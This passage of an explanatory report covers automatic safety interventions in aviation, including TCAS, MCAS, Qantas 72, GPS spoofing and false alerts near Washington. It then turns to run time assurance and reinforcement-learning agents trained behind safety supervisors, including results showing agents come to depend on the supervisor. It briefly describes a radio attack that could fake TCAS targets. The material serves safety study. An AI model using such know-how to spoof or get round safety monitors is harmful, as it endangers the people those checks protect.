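A clear rule that every crew knows is not enough to prevent a collision. The rule must also give priority to whichever source of instructions coordinates both aircraft, and in the last half minute that is normally TCAS. Suppose the rule at Überlingen had been to obey the controller first and follow TCAS only when the controller was silent. The Tupolev crew would have descended, as the controller told them to. The Boeing crew had no contrary instruction from the controller, so they would have followed TCAS and descended as well, and the aircraft would still have collided even though both crews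 obeyed the rule.

TCAS can give the worse instruction, for example when a controller knows about a clearance or a third aircraft that makes its order unwise. But the crew cannot investigate the disagreement in the five seconds they have to respond, and a crew that tries will probably start the manoeuvre too late. Under the rule, crews will follow some bad orders, but their behaviour will be predictable. This is possible only because airlines and authorities decide before the flight which instruction takes priority.

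### The Potomac, January 2025

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last two minutes.

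| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller points out the jet to the helicopter crew. The instructor pilot reports it in sight and gets permission to keep clear of it visually |
| 26 | A conflict alert begins on the controller's equipment |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they can see the jet. At about the same time, TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" in the jet, which is 448 ft above the ground |
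| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of its pilots is pressing the transmit switch and the crew miss the key words |
| 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation |
| 1 | The jet's pilots pull the nose up sharply |

When the instructor first reported the jet in sight, it was 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five aircraft approaching from the south. The NTSB concludes that he probably identified the wrong one. The helicopter was also higher than its route allowed, and its altimeters probably read about 100 ft too low, so the crew thought they were within the limit.

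TCAS worked as designed in the jet. It issues no RAs to a descending aircraft below 900 ft, so the crew received only the TA, and they had learned not to manoeuvre on a TA alone. The assumption that failed in this case was that a dangerous encounter would happen at a height where TCAS issues RAs.

The TA did not announce where to look. The FAA estimates that pilots need about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft as a threat, decide what to do and get their own aircraft to respond. That left the jet's crew perhaps 7 of the remaining 19 or 20 seconds to find a dim helicopter against the city lights, while turning toward a short runway in gusty wind. When investigators repeated the approach in a simulator, one crew rated the workload as intolerable, and one of its pilots said the real flight would have been harder.

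An RA would probably have made a difference. Just above the height below which RAs are inhibited, TCAS issues RAs 15 seconds before closest approach. The jet was descending at roughly 450 ft per minute. If TCAS had ordered a climb at that point and the crew had responded in the standard way, the jet would have been about 260 ft above its actual path when it reached the helicopter. That is a rough estimate, but well over the 100 ft that defines a near mid-air collision.

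Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, calls the limit a trade-off against nuisance alerts, but the NTSB, in its full report, questions whether it still needs to be so high. Under the original limits, aircraft waiting on the ground to depart set off RAs in arriving aircraft. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would remove many of these alerts, but nobody has lowered the limits in response.

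Few pilots seem to know the exact height at which TCAS stops giving RAs. Investigators asked five PSA pilots, and only one answered correctly. A pilot who does not know the height may take the absence of an RA to mean that the traffic is not a serious threat. The display shows "TA ONLY" when RAs are inhibited, but a pilot in a low turn at night has little time to read it.

### Replaying the collision with other equipment

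MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with different equipment on the two aircraft. It ran each version at least 100 times with varying errors in the surveillance data. The simulated pilots ignored TAs and followed every first RA after five seconds.

| Equipment | Result compared with the actual equipment |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with RAs down to 300 ft | Risk of a near collision falls by more than 65% |
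| ACAS Xa on the jet, with present limits | TA comes 8 seconds earlier, but still no RA |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with RAs down to 300 ft | Risk falls by more than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, jet unchanged | Risk falls by more than 50% |

Most of the benefit comes from lowering the limit, which removes about two-thirds of the risk even with the existing TCAS. The NTSB report's summary describes the 90% as a reduction in collision risk, but the laboratory measured near collisions, about a tenth of which would be actual collisions.

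These figures cover one encounter already known to have ended in a collision, and they do not include the needless orders that a lower limit would cause. There could be many such orders around this airport, where airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically of each other about 390 times a month in the years before the accident. An RA at 300 ft would usually mean abandoning the landing, and a crew told to descend at that height would be in danger of hitting the ground. The simulation is good evidence that the present limit leads to deaths in some encounters, but not that 300 ft is the right replacement.

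FlightGlobal reported that Neal Suchy, the FAA's TCAS programme manager, presented a replay of the collision at an NTSB hearing in July 2025. In the replay, with no change to the jet, a prototype ACAS Xr on the helicopter gave its crew a TA 73 seconds before the collision, more than 50 seconds before the jet's crew received theirs.

It is less certain what the helicopter crew would have done with those 73 seconds. They had reported the traffic in sight 44 seconds earlier and might have assumed that the alert referred to the aircraft they were already watching. A display showing the jet's position and direction would have made that mistake less likely. The prototype stops alerting below 200 ft, so it gave no alert in some of the laboratory's runs. The laboratory expects a significantly larger benefit if that limit is lowered to 100 ft.

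The helicopter crew's tablets ran an application that could show nearby traffic and could have issued an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But army pilots did not usually look at the tablets while flying low along the river, and their helmets could not receive the sound. The application also gives no spoken alerts below 250 ft, and the helicopter was only 9 ft above that limit.

### The NTSB's findings and the response

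The NTSB put the FAA's decisions first among the causes, above all the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach and the failure to review the route or act on warnings. It also blamed the heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, the tower's high workload, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about altimeter errors. It did not name TCAS as the probable cause, but it listed the limits of the warning systems on both aircraft among the contributing factors.

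Addressing the route before the TCAS limit seems right. The route could leave very little vertical distance between a helicopter and a landing jet, in a place where TCAS, the last layer of protection, could not give an order. Lowering the TCAS limit would have added a chance of rescue in an encounter that moving the route would have prevented. The FAA removed that part of the route from its charts in March 2025.

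Evidence of the danger had been available for years. A near-collision at almost the same place in 2013 led a group of controllers to propose moving or eliminating the route, but the proposal failed. Ground receivers recorded about 15 RAs a month within ten nautical miles of the airport, many set off by helicopters. The helicopter operators were largely unaware of these RAs because a pilot without TCAS receives no alert when the other aircraft does.

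The final report contains 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Several concern Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), by which an aircraft transmits its own satellite position and velocity. Most aircraft in controlled American airspace must transmit these data, but they need not be able to receive them. The NTSB wants the FAA to require:

- reception of ADS-B, with a traffic display and audible alerts, wherever transmission is already compulsory
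- ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and its installation on existing ones
- ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace, once its standard is published
- lower limits for alerts in ACAS Xa, if an FAA evaluation finds them safe

It also recommends that TAs announce the position of the other aircraft, and that the FAA promptly tell operators when one of their aircraft has set off an RA.

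Carrying this out will take time even if the FAA agrees. The standard for ACAS Xa dates from 2018, but as of the NTSB's report no airline was using the system and no equipment was available for the type of jet involved. Airbus and Boeing would not fit a system they could not certify in Europe, and European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025.

NTSB recommendations do not bind the FAA, so much depends on Congress. The bill on adopting ACAS X had not been enacted a year after the collision. Later in 2026, an AVweb article, apparently written by a supplier of ADS-B equipment, still described lawmakers as "proposing" compulsory ADS-B reception, which suggests that no requirement had yet become law. The FAA had rejected further ADS-B requirements in November 2024, two months before the accident, but one of its senior officials supported them at the NTSB's hearing.

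### Near-misses in 2026, and the missing successes

TCAS has also worked in several recent American encounters. In April 2026 a controller at Nashville put two Southwest jets on converging paths, one climbing after take-off and the other circling after an abandoned landing. ConsumerAffairs' *Another airline close call over the weekend* reports that TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the jets passed about 500 ft apart. TCAS does not order descents below 1,100 ft, so the jet told to descend must have been above that height. If the jets had been a few hundred feet lower, the crews might have heard only a "traffic, traffic" alert, with no instruction to climb or descend.

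AVweb reported that two airliners came "within seconds of colliding" over Atlanta that summer before their crews followed TCAS orders. The article gives no measured distances.

Another case shows why such events are hard to count as rescues. After a TCAS alert, a JetBlue crew climbed to avoid a light aircraft west of Fort Lauderdale. The FAA said the aircraft had kept the required separation throughout (Scripps News, 2026). The climb may have preserved that separation or been unnecessary.

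Investigators rarely settle such questions, because they concentrate on accidents and the most serious incidents. When two crews follow their orders and pass safely, usually nobody is hurt and the flights continue. Few if any of the 1,084 encounters in the European radar study probably led to an inquiry as large as the one into Überlingen. The 15 a month around Washington would amount to about 180 a year at one airport.

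The three investigations therefore cannot provide a failure rate for TCAS, because dividing failures by investigated cases would greatly overstate it. Investigations can establish how a failure happened, and one clear case is enough to expose a missing rule, as the Japanese near-collision did.

Encounters that end safely and are never investigated can also reveal hazards. During the Potomac inquiry, one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off RAs in airliners approaching Washington, and it changed its procedures to make such encounters less likely.

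## Incidents in which the automatic intervention was wrong

At Überlingen and over the Potomac, the danger that TCAS detected was real. An automatic system can also intervene when there is no danger, because it acts on what its sensors report. If a sensor fails or a stray radio signal interferes, the system can calculate the last safe moment correctly from false data and take over an aircraft that was flying safely. Waiting until the last moment does not prevent this, because the false data indicate that the moment has arrived.

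The worst cases involve flight control functions, which have more direct authority over an airliner than TCAS does.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s, not to avoid collisions. The MAX has larger engines, mounted further forward, which tend to raise the nose at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When a sensor reported too high an angle while the pilot was flying by hand, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It is relevant here because it took control without checking that the danger was real.

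On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people aboard died, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a page from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which took part in the Indonesian inquiry. A summary of that inquiry, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), explains that MCAS took its data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty, and that Boeing had not disclosed the function. The same fault had affected the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew recorded it incompletely and nobody corrected it.

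Indonesian investigators told the families of the Lion Air victims that MCAS relied too heavily on one angle-of-attack sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The 737 MAX had two of these sensors, and comparing them would have revealed that they disagreed.

Boeing had also treated the pilots as a safeguard. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the company followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had not examined what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly several times in a row, and it had classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong and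 did not support that classification.

TCAS similarly assumes that pilots respond in five seconds, but they hear a specific order and have practised following it. The Lion Air pilots, who had never heard of MCAS, had to work out why the nose kept dropping and recognise the problem as a fault for which they had a checklist. Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. Pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches, but it then started again. To stop it, they had to cut electrical power to the stabiliser motor.

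An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard and bringing the death toll from the two 737 MAX crashes to 346, Malaysiakini reports. Boeing and the FAA had already told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault, so instructions to crews had not made the original design safe. The full Indonesian report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), reprints Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's emergency directive.

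Boeing then changed the design. According to Flightradar24, MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Its input is also limited to an amount the pilot can overcome with the control column.

### Qantas flight 72

The Airbus A330's computers compared angle-of-attack data from three sources but still acted on a false reading. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 ft from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send short bursts of false values, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011). The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received both stall and overspeed warnings, although the aircraft was flying normally.

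Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 ft before returning to its assigned altitude. Less than three minutes after the first upset, the computers pushed the nose down again, to 3.5°, and the aircraft lost 400 ft.

The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been seated with their seat belts unfastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first upset.

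The computers' intervention was meant to prevent a stall. A wing stalls and loses lift if its angle of attack becomes too high, so the A330's computers lower the nose when the angle nears its limit. Until then, the pilot has control. This is run time assurance, with the pilot as the primary controller.

For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which excludes a single false one. The positions of the angle-of-attack sensors created aerodynamic problems, so Airbus used the average of units 1 and 2 for this measurement and kept unit 3 as a check. If unit 1 or 2 deviated from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings without repeating the check. The table shows how two false readings 1.2 seconds apart could lead the computers to use false data.

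| Time | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° |
| 0 s, false reading | 50.6° | 2° | 2° | 2° (held) |
| 0.6 s | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (held) |
| 1.2 s, false reading | 50.6° | 2° | 2° | 26.3° |

The second false reading on the flight was 50.6°, and ATSB gives the resulting value as 26°. The other readings in the table are round figures for illustration. The middle value would have been 2° in every row. A false reading above 58° would have done less harm. With unit 2 at 2°, the resulting value would have exceeded 30°, and the computers would have switched to a mode without one of the two functions that pushed the nose down.

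The faulty unit's self-test did not prevent this because it marked the position and attitude data as invalid but passed the air data as valid. The unit had apparently attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, and most of the resulting numbers were within the permitted range. The ATSB could not establish what had triggered the fault.

Airbus had introduced the flaw in 1991 or 1992 while correcting a different problem found in flight tests. Reviews, safety assessments, simulations and tests all missed it because none covered a unit that sent repeated false readings at that interval. The filter otherwise worked well, removing almost all the false angle-of-attack readings on the flight. This was the only such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That rate, about 3.6 per 100 million hours, is within the certification limit for a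 failure of this severity.

The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused the loss of the aircraft. Each command lasted less than two seconds. One of the two functions had no effect below 500 ft, and the other was off during approach and at low speed. These restrictions prevented a strong pitch-down close to the ground, where a similar error in MCAS was fatal.

The crew stopped trusting the aircraft's automation. The captain flew the rest of the way by hand, although the second autopilot would have worked. The ATSB thought this was understandable, because he could react faster to another pitch-down, but flying manually added to a heavy workload. Repeated alarms and changing fault messages made it hard to identify the cause.

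Airbus soon told crews to switch off the affected unit if the fault recurred. On 27 December 2008, the crew of another Qantas A330 did this 28 seconds after the fault began, which removed the risk of a pitch-down. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and made the computers reject an inconsistent unit for the rest of the flight.

More sensors would not help if the fault lay in the flight control computer. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down for four to five seconds over Florida before the autopilot corrected it. According to preliminary information in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the pitch-down probably happened as control passed from one flight computer to another. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes Airbus's finding that the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when running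 a particular software version. The Belgian solar research centre SIDC doubts that the Sun was responsible, since no burst of solar particles was under way, and reports that most experts favour a cosmic ray as the explanation. Either could corrupt a computer's memory even if every sensor was working correctly.

### False TCAS orders near Washington

In March 2025, little more than a month after the Potomac collision, crews approaching the same Washington airport received TCAS orders to avoid aircraft that were not there. In a letter citing an FAA briefing, U.S. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (2025) reported ten false resolution advisories (RAs) and three abandoned approaches in the first week of the month.

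According to the letter, the FAA traced the alerts to Secret Service equipment for detecting or stopping drones. The FAA had approved the equipment for a particular range of frequencies, with filters to protect neighbouring ones, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits without notifying the FAA. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blamed tests by the Secret Service and the Navy on 1 March and said that the FAA had warned against them.

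The Secret Service denied testing such equipment on that date, according to FLYING Magazine's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The denial may not contradict the FAA's finding, since the equipment could have been in operational use or active on another day. Larsen and Thompson asked whether the equipment was being tested or used in response to a possible drone. Shepardson's *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (2026) still attributed the alerts to testing, citing the FAA and Cruz.

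Some of the false orders told crews to descend during their approach, according to Cruz's statement in DroneXL (2025). AirlineGeeks' *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* describes an alert at roughly 1,200 ft, about 100 ft above the height at which TCAS stops ordering descents. That limit and the pilots' view of the ground were probably the main protections against a dangerous descent. Crews will usually follow a false RA because RAs take priority over other instructions.

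Researchers in Italy and Switzerland found that an attacker could use radio signals to make non-existent aircraft appear on TCAS displays, and might also trigger unwanted RAs. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, judged in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* that this was possible in a laboratory but unlikely elsewhere, because it requires very specific conditions. CISA knew of no public case, but said that no mitigation was available. A separate weakness could stop TCAS from issuing RAs, but a newer transponder or ACAS X corrects it.

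CISA judged deliberate attacks to be unlikely. False resolution advisories (RAs) may be more likely than such attacks, because equipment meant for another purpose apparently produced some by accident near Washington.

### False terrain warnings and lost trust

Airliners have a ground proximity warning system, which warns the pilots to pull up but does not take control. Its look-ahead function compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, as Auto GCAS does. Spoofing, in which a transmitter imitates navigation satellites, can make the aircraft calculate a false position. If an airliner is flying safely at 9,000 ft over a plain but its false position is among mountains 10,000 ft high, the system calculates that the aircraft is 1,000 ft below the terrain and issues a warning.

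Since 2024 this has become common near several conflict zones. A working group of about 950 people, organised by the flight crew association OPSGROUP, named the degraded terrain warnings as its greatest safety concern. In findings published by ICAO, the group described the number of false alerts as "astounding". The warning system may not work correctly even after the real satellite signal returns, and false warnings can come hours later, near the aircraft's destination, where a real warning would be most valuable.

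There is good evidence that pilots have come to distrust the warnings. OPSGROUP reports that many crews now inhibit the system. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reports that airlines brief pilots on when to ignore a false "pull up" command, and that some pilots have pulled up unnecessarily. In GPS Daily's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots*, an unnamed manager at a European airline says its policy is for crews to fly the emergency manoeuvre the first time, even if they think the alarm is false, and to switch the alarm off if it repeats and they have found no danger.

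These accounts do not show how many crews switch the system off. In a poll of 2,000 flight crew, 70% rated their concern about spoofing as very high or extreme, according to RNT Foundation's *70% of Flight Crews*, but concerned pilots may still trust the warnings, and they may have been more likely to answer. Switching off is also sometimes officially advised, as when the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) suggests inhibiting the look-ahead function at cruising altitude if the airline has an approved procedure. This reduces protection only slightly while the aircraft is far above the ground, provided the crew remember to restore the function before descending.

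The greater danger is that pilots get used to false alarms. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told ABC 17 News that this normalisation was "the true danger". As an invented example, suppose a crew on an affected route gets a false warning on one flight in 20 and a real one on one flight in 100,000. There would be 5,000 false warnings for every real one. A pilot who ignored them all would almost always be right, and each harmless result would make the next warning easier to ignore.

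### Comparison with Auto GCAS

The table compares these systems with Auto GCAS on five features that could prevent a false intervention or limit its harm.

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the redesign | A330 in 2008 | TCAS | Terrain warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Satellite and inertial navigation | One sensor | Three units, average of two | Relies on other aircraft's radio replies | Satellite position for look-ahead warnings |
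| Self-checks | Must pass before a fly-up | No comparison between sensors | Missed one pattern of errors | Did not reject the false signals | May stay unreliable after spoofing ends |
| Length of intervention | A few seconds | Repeated | Under 2 seconds, twice | Until the conflict ends | Warning only |
| Pilot override | Switch or firm push on the stick | Pulling the column did not stop it | No response for about 2 seconds | Pilot normally flies the order | Pilot decides |
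| Disclosure to the crew | Briefings, and chevrons before a fly-up | Crews did not know of it | Nobody knew of the flaw | Crews knew the system but had no notice of the interference | Airlines brief crews about spoofing |

Auto GCAS compares well with the original MCAS on every point, but its advantage in sensors over the A330 is doubtful. Satellite and inertial navigation work in different ways, but an F-16 may carry both in a single unit, so both can fail together, as happened off Korea. Spoofing should be less of a problem than it is for airliners, because military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals that are harder to imitate.

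The self-checks are a stronger safeguard because Auto GCAS goes inactive when they fail, whereas an airliner's flight controls cannot simply shut down. But a check can only reject errors it can detect, and the A330's air data unit sent false values as valid.

A short intervention limits how far a false command can take the aircraft, but one lasting two seconds injured 119 people on the Qantas flight. Fighter pilots are better protected because they are strapped in and can cancel a fly-up if they are conscious and realise it is wrong. Disclosing known faults to pilots helps them do this, as it helped the second Qantas crew, who had a procedure for the fault that had confused the first.

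The danger of a mistaken intervention may depend largely on the direction of the manoeuvre. A needless fly-up normally takes the aircraft away from the ground, whereas a false nose-down command soon after take-off can kill everyone aboard. If Auto GCAS has wrong data about the aircraft's attitude, its fly-up may not take the aircraft away from the ground.

This comparison covers only design, because the Air Force publishes no count of false fly-ups. Even a record with no false fly-ups would not rule out a rare flaw. The A330 and A340 had one such pitch-down in 28 million flight hours. If 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year, they would need more than 230 years to fly that many hours.

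## Experiments with learned controllers under a last-moment supervisor

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but it also works without predicting what the pilot will do next. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, therefore class the pilot as a "black box", a component that engineers know only by its inputs and outputs. They class trained neural networks the same way. Engineers can read every number inside a network and still not know how it will behave in a new situation.

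### Why the main controller can stay unverified

In run time assurance, the monitor tests each command before it takes effect. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with the car and the wall. The car can accelerate or brake at a rate of up to 1, and its safety margin is −2x₁ − x₂². Every 0.1 units of time, the monitor calculates where the driver's command would put the car. If the margin there is zero or more, the command goes through. Otherwise, the car brakes fully.

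Suppose the car is 8 units from the wall and the driver asks for full acceleration. At a speed of 3.8, the margin after the next step would be 0.02, so the monitor accepts the command. At 3.9 it would be −0.79, so the car brakes instead. Full braking holds the margin at 0.79, which keeps the car in its safe set. A car that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, whatever the driver commands, even if the driver is trying to hit the wall.

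The Robotarium is a laboratory whose small wheeled robots outsiders can program over the internet. Its staff cannot check every program that users submit, so they rely on a filter that prevents collisions whatever the program commands. Even the backup controller can be unverified if the monitor checks each recovery the backup proposes and stores the last one that passed. If the backup fails to find a new recovery, the vehicle follows the stored one.

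### Switching and the smallest correction

Auto GCAS switches from the pilot's commands to a fixed manoeuvre. A filter can instead choose the safe command closest to the one it receives. Such filters usually limit how fast the margin may shrink, to avoid a sudden correction at the boundary. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives one form of this rule, in which the margin after each step must be at least a fixed fraction of the margin before it. The table applies both methods to the car, 8 units from the wall, with a driver who always asks for an acceleration of 1. It uses a fraction of nine-tenths, chosen for illustration.

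| Speed | Switching | Smallest correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (accepted) | 1 (accepted) |
| 3 | 1 (accepted) | 0.16 |
| 3.8 | 1 (accepted) | −0.79 |
| 3.9 | −1 (full braking) | −0.90 |

Making the smallest correction is gentler than switching but begins earlier, as was also the case with the blended commands in the Guardrails flights. According to Hobbs and colleagues, switching can happen rapidly back and forth near the boundary, which wears out moving parts and makes the ride unpleasant.

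### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only if the vehicle behaves like its model. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 0.8, so it needs 10 units to stop from a speed of 4. A monitor that assumes a dry road starts braking 8 units from the wall, and the car hits the wall at a speed of about 1.8. Designers can allow for this by requiring a safe recovery under every disturbance within a stated range. The monitor then acts earlier, but a disturbance outside that range can still cause a crash.

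The monitor also needs to measure the state it protects, which for the car means position and speed. False measurements can trigger a needless recovery, as on the Qantas A330, or hide a real danger.

Somebody must also write the boundary in advance as an inequality that a computer can check. This is easy for a wall or a minimum distance between aircraft, but for less precise requirements it can be the hardest part of the work. Hobbs and colleagues quote the view that specification is "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

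Finally, there must be a way to recover from every state that the monitor allows. A ground vehicle can stop, an aeroplane can circle clear of terrain, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Recovery is harder when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. One modular design avoids the ground first and may cross the geofence while doing so. A system that plans for both at once could find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

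Returning control is also difficult when the main controller is a network. The student in Arizona woke up and could fly again, but a network that commanded a dive because of a flaw may command the same dive once it has control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery controller, which returns control as soon as possible, from a reversionary controller, which finishes the task itself at lower performance. A faulty network probably requires a reversionary controller, which is much harder to build than a controller that only has to pull up.

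They also advise against run time assurance in some cases. If a simple controller can do the job, or if engineers can check the main controller exhaustively, a supervisor only adds cost, components that can fail and openings for an attacker. It may also complicate the system needlessly if a failure would threaten neither safety nor the mission. The supervisor itself needs checking, and a second supervisor added to check the first would need checking too. Engineers usually deal with this by keeping the switching logic and the backup simple enough to verify.

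### Do agents come to rely on the supervisor?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. A supervisor can prevent damage during this trial and error, but the agent may then never learn to stay safe without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 agents in simulation, ten in each arrangement from different random starting points, and tested every agent 100 times with the supervisor on and 100 times with it off.

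One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the others, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from another and had to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The supervisor enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer, from about 0.5 m/s at 150 m to about 0.24 m/s at 20 m. In some arrangements, the agent lost a little reward whenever the supervisor intervened.

In the following experiments, the supervisor simulates a backup manoeuvre and switches to it at the last moment, as Auto GCAS does. The agents learned with PPO, a common training method.

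| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, supervisor on | Success, supervisor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained without a penalty failed about two-thirds of the time once the supervisor was turned off. Penalties reduced the agents' dependence on the supervisor but did not eliminate it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent and that chance plays a large part, since agents trained in the same way from different starting points differed.

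A success rate can also hide unsafe behaviour. In two-dimensional docking, with a supervisor that uses a safe set worked out in advance, the success rate barely changed when the supervisor was off, but the agents broke a safety limit on more time steps.

| Training | Success, supervisor on | Success, supervisor off | Steps in violation, supervisor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
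| No supervisor, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
| Supervisor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Supervisor, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |

Agents trained without a penalty exceeded the speed limit for more than half of each run, whether or not they had trained with a supervisor. The penalty therefore taught agents to respect the limit, and the supervisor raised their success rate. Across their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues likewise conclude that a well-designed reward matters more than protection during training.

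Another arrangement recorded the supervisor's corrected command as if the agent had chosen it. This was the worst arrangement for PPO, although one might expect it to teach by example. In two-dimensional docking with the same supervisor, none of the agents trained this way succeeded, even with the supervisor on. On the pendulum, they lasted the full 200 steps with the supervisor and an average of 65 without it.

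During training, supervisors that switched at the last moment let agents explore more than those that made small, early corrections, and the agents performed better in the long run. All these results come from three simulated tasks in which the agents knew their position and speed perfectly, so the percentages would probably not carry over to a real aircraft.

### When reliance is acceptable

A controller's reliance on the supervisor may not matter if the supervisor will always be on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can train behind a safety filter and still perform as well as the best possible safe controller. The method treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent can propose any action, but only safe actions are carried out, so it learns which proposals lead to the best safe results. In the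 paper's simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way never broke a safety limit during training and performed at least as well as agents without a filter.

The theorem requires a perfect filter, which blocks every action that would leave the largest possible safe set and no others. The agent must also start in that set, the environment must not change, and the same filter must stay on after training. Under these conditions, the agent does not need to learn to propose safe actions, because the filter blocks unsafe ones before they do harm.

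In an aircraft, the supervisor may not always be available, because Auto GCAS shuts down when a sensor it needs has failed. Human pilots have learned to fly without it, but the docking agents whose success fell from 92% to 34% had never had to work without their supervisor. If a fault disabled it, they would face a task they had not learned to do safely. Lyons and colleagues feared this kind of reliance in pilots. It is much easier to measure in software, because an experimenter can switch the supervisor off without risking lives.

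More recent papers differ on whether a learned controller should rely on the supervisor. *Learning When to Act* (2026) accepts reliance and treats the supervisor as a safety floor that the controller can use in operation. Its controllers also choose how long to wait before the next command. Without the supervisor and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a small drone. The drone also strayed about three times as far from its target state. The experiment removed the supervisor and the penalty together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

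Yang and colleagues want a controller that needs no supervisor after training. They filter unsafe commands in simulation and adjust the reward, so that the network learns from both the commands it proposed and how the filter changed them. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs without a filter. This result is encouraging, but removing the filter also removes its guarantee, so the only evidence that the controller is safe comes from tests.

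In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a simulated drifting car heavily at first and less as training went on. The decline is a hopeful sign, but it doesn't prove that the learned controller could drive safely without the filter. The comparison covers three sample episodes, and even rare corrections may be essential to safety.

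Training without a supervisor doesn't solve the problem either. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In a second task, an unshielded agent never learned to avoid an opponent.

Working out a safe set by hand may be impossible for complicated robots, so researchers have begun to train the filter as well. In *FAITH* (2026), an agent without a filter stayed safe in 22% of runs on a pushing task, while a controller trained through the learned filter reached 100% in one set of tests. But safety fell when the filter's training data excluded the backup controller's experience, possibly because the filter then had to evaluate situations unlike any it was trained on. A learned filter thus brings back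 the problem that run time assurance was meant to avoid, because safety again depends on a network.

### From simulation to the X-62A

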